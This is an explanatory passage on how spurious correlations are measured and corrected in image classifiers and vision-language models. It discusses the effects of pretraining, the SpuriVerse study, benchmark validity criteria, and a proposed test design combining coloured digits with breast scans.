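Researchers usually train small networks from scratch on coloured digits, whereas most people now start from a pretrained model. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on ordinary Waterbirds. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy fell from 65.7% to 12.8% for standard training, from 83.1% to 15.7% for JTT, and from 90.6% to 50.8% for retraining the last layer on balanced images. A high score on this benchmark can therefore come more from the pretrained features than from the correction method. However, the dataset is small, so training from scratch would be difficult even without a spurious background.

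Alavi found a similar difference. On the bird photographs, with a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer on edited images reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. On small photographs with four spurious features and no pretraining, retraining only the last layer reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining the whole network.

Pretraining can also introduce its own spurious features. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP models that had never trained on ImageNet's labels were also affected, though much less. Their web training data also contained watermarked cartons.

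Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations in large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Nobody can set a bias ratio in these models' training data, so the researchers worked backwards from mistakes:

1. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly.
2. GPT-4o, and then human reviewers, picked out mistakes that a misleading cue could explain, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. This left 194 questions.
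3. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it.
4. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models. This left 124.

None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original 124 pictures, where guessing would average 40.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.03%, compared with 85.48% on ordinary questions. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had failed. o3 scored 50.00% on the new pictures with the cue, which are a somewhat fairer test. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how often current models make such mistakes.

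The fine-tuning experiment is more informative because it tests a correction. Yang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on generated pictures with misleading cues, then tested it on correlations it had not seen. Accuracy on the original pictures rose from 41.60% to 80.00%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.44% to 56.80%. When they added ordinary questions to the training data, accuracy was 71.20% on the original pictures and 64.72% on ordinary questions. The model may have learned partly to avoid the most obvious answer, which helps only when that answer is wrong. LfF's loss of accuracy on uncorrelated digits has a similar explanation. In both cases, a test with only misleading images would not have revealed the loss.

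### What agreement between benchmarks shows

Success on several benchmarks may not make up for the weaknesses of each. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results and found that the benchmarks often rank methods differently. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

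They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks of similar difficulty should rank methods similarly. To measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation, they compare how well two models predict the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its images $X$:

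$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{standard model})}$$

The reweighted model gives each group a weight inversely proportional to its size. A high $K$ means reweighting helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is a major obstacle. CelebA had a $K$ of 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and coloured MNIST 0.80, while NICO++ had −0.47. This difference may explain why NICO++ and Waterbirds favour different methods. The photograph set ImageNetBG failed all three requirements.

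Bell and colleagues recommend choosing the method that does best on the valid benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of the user's own data. In their test, this gave the best or joint-best choice on five of eight datasets, usually by a small margin. It failed on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The closest benchmark was coloured MNIST, and the method that did best on it scored 72.31% on MetaShift, compared with 80.00% for the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks.

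$K$ is also undefined when the correlation is complete, because the reweighted model needs training examples from every group. Users with fully correlated data therefore cannot use $K$ to find the closest benchmark.

Agreement between benchmarks is the strongest evidence when they differ in design. Coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 both have one easy spurious feature in every image, so a method that depends on that design can succeed on both. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut. They do not show that the model uses features relevant to the task, and it may have switched to an unlabelled shortcut.

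### What synthetic tests are good for

Researchers who build the images know every feature in them and can change one at a time. Jung and colleagues could therefore delete the last 0.5% of conflicting images, after which LfF's accuracy collapsed. In a natural dataset, they would first have had to find those images, and could not have been sure they had found them all. Alavi's exact edits likewise allowed tests of all 16 combinations of four features, each agreeing or conflicting.

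Synthetic data can also include some complications that the standard versions leave out. Joshi and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which both the amount of noise and the difficulty of the spurious feature can be adjusted. Methods that infer groups from a network's behaviour struggled to find subtler spurious features, and methods that use group labels performed worse when even a small share of class labels were wrong.

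Failure on a simple test such as coloured digits is more informative than success. If a method cannot ignore colour on digits, where colour is easy to separate from shape, there is little reason to trust it on scans. Success shows only that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Tests on small images take little compute, so researchers can use them to find failures before moving to scans.

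### A test design that covers the gaps

The following design combines controlled digits with real scans. The digits have two spurious features. One is the colour of the strokes, which shares pixels with the shape, and the other is the position of a small grey square at the edge of the image, outside the shape.

1. **Fix the information in advance.** Researchers choose all settings using only held-back images with the same correlations as the training set. If a method needs anything else, such as balanced labels or a description of the task, they report it and offer the same information to the competing methods.
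2. **Vary strength and prevalence separately.** Each spurious feature appears in 10%, 50% or 100% of the training images, and where it appears it matches the label 95%, 99.5% or 100% of the time. Elsewhere the strokes are white and there is no square. With one further set in which neither feature is related to the label, this makes ten training sets.
3. **Render every test digit in four ways.** Both spurious features agree with the digit, only the colour conflicts, only the square conflicts, or both conflict and point to different wrong digits. Researchers report accuracy for all four versions, along with how often the classifier's answer follows the shape, the colour and the square.
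4. **Reverse the task.** Colour becomes the core feature, and a method that uses outside information receives the corresponding information about colour. A method that uses none would return the same classifier, so its score on colour is already available from the previous step.
5. **Use two kinds of network.** One is a small network trained from scratch and the other a pretrained one. With three random seeds, each method needs 60 training runs for the original task.
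6. **Repeat the test on breast scans.** The field-strength data test a spurious feature that people cannot see. A ResNet-50 scored 52% there with standard training and 77% on data without the correlation, which gives a rough floor and target. The ethnicity data test whether a correction does harm when standard training already reaches 72%.
7. **Test vision-language models with pairs of images.** Each pair shows the same scene with and without a misleading cue, and the test includes ordinary questions on which the obvious answer is correct.

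Researchers should also decide beforehand what counts as failure. A reasonable rule is that a method fails if it loses more than two points on the uncorrelated digits, or if it does worse than standard training on any of the three versions in which a spurious feature conflicts. If a method passes only at 100% prevalence, researchers should limit their published claim to data in which every example carries the spurious feature.
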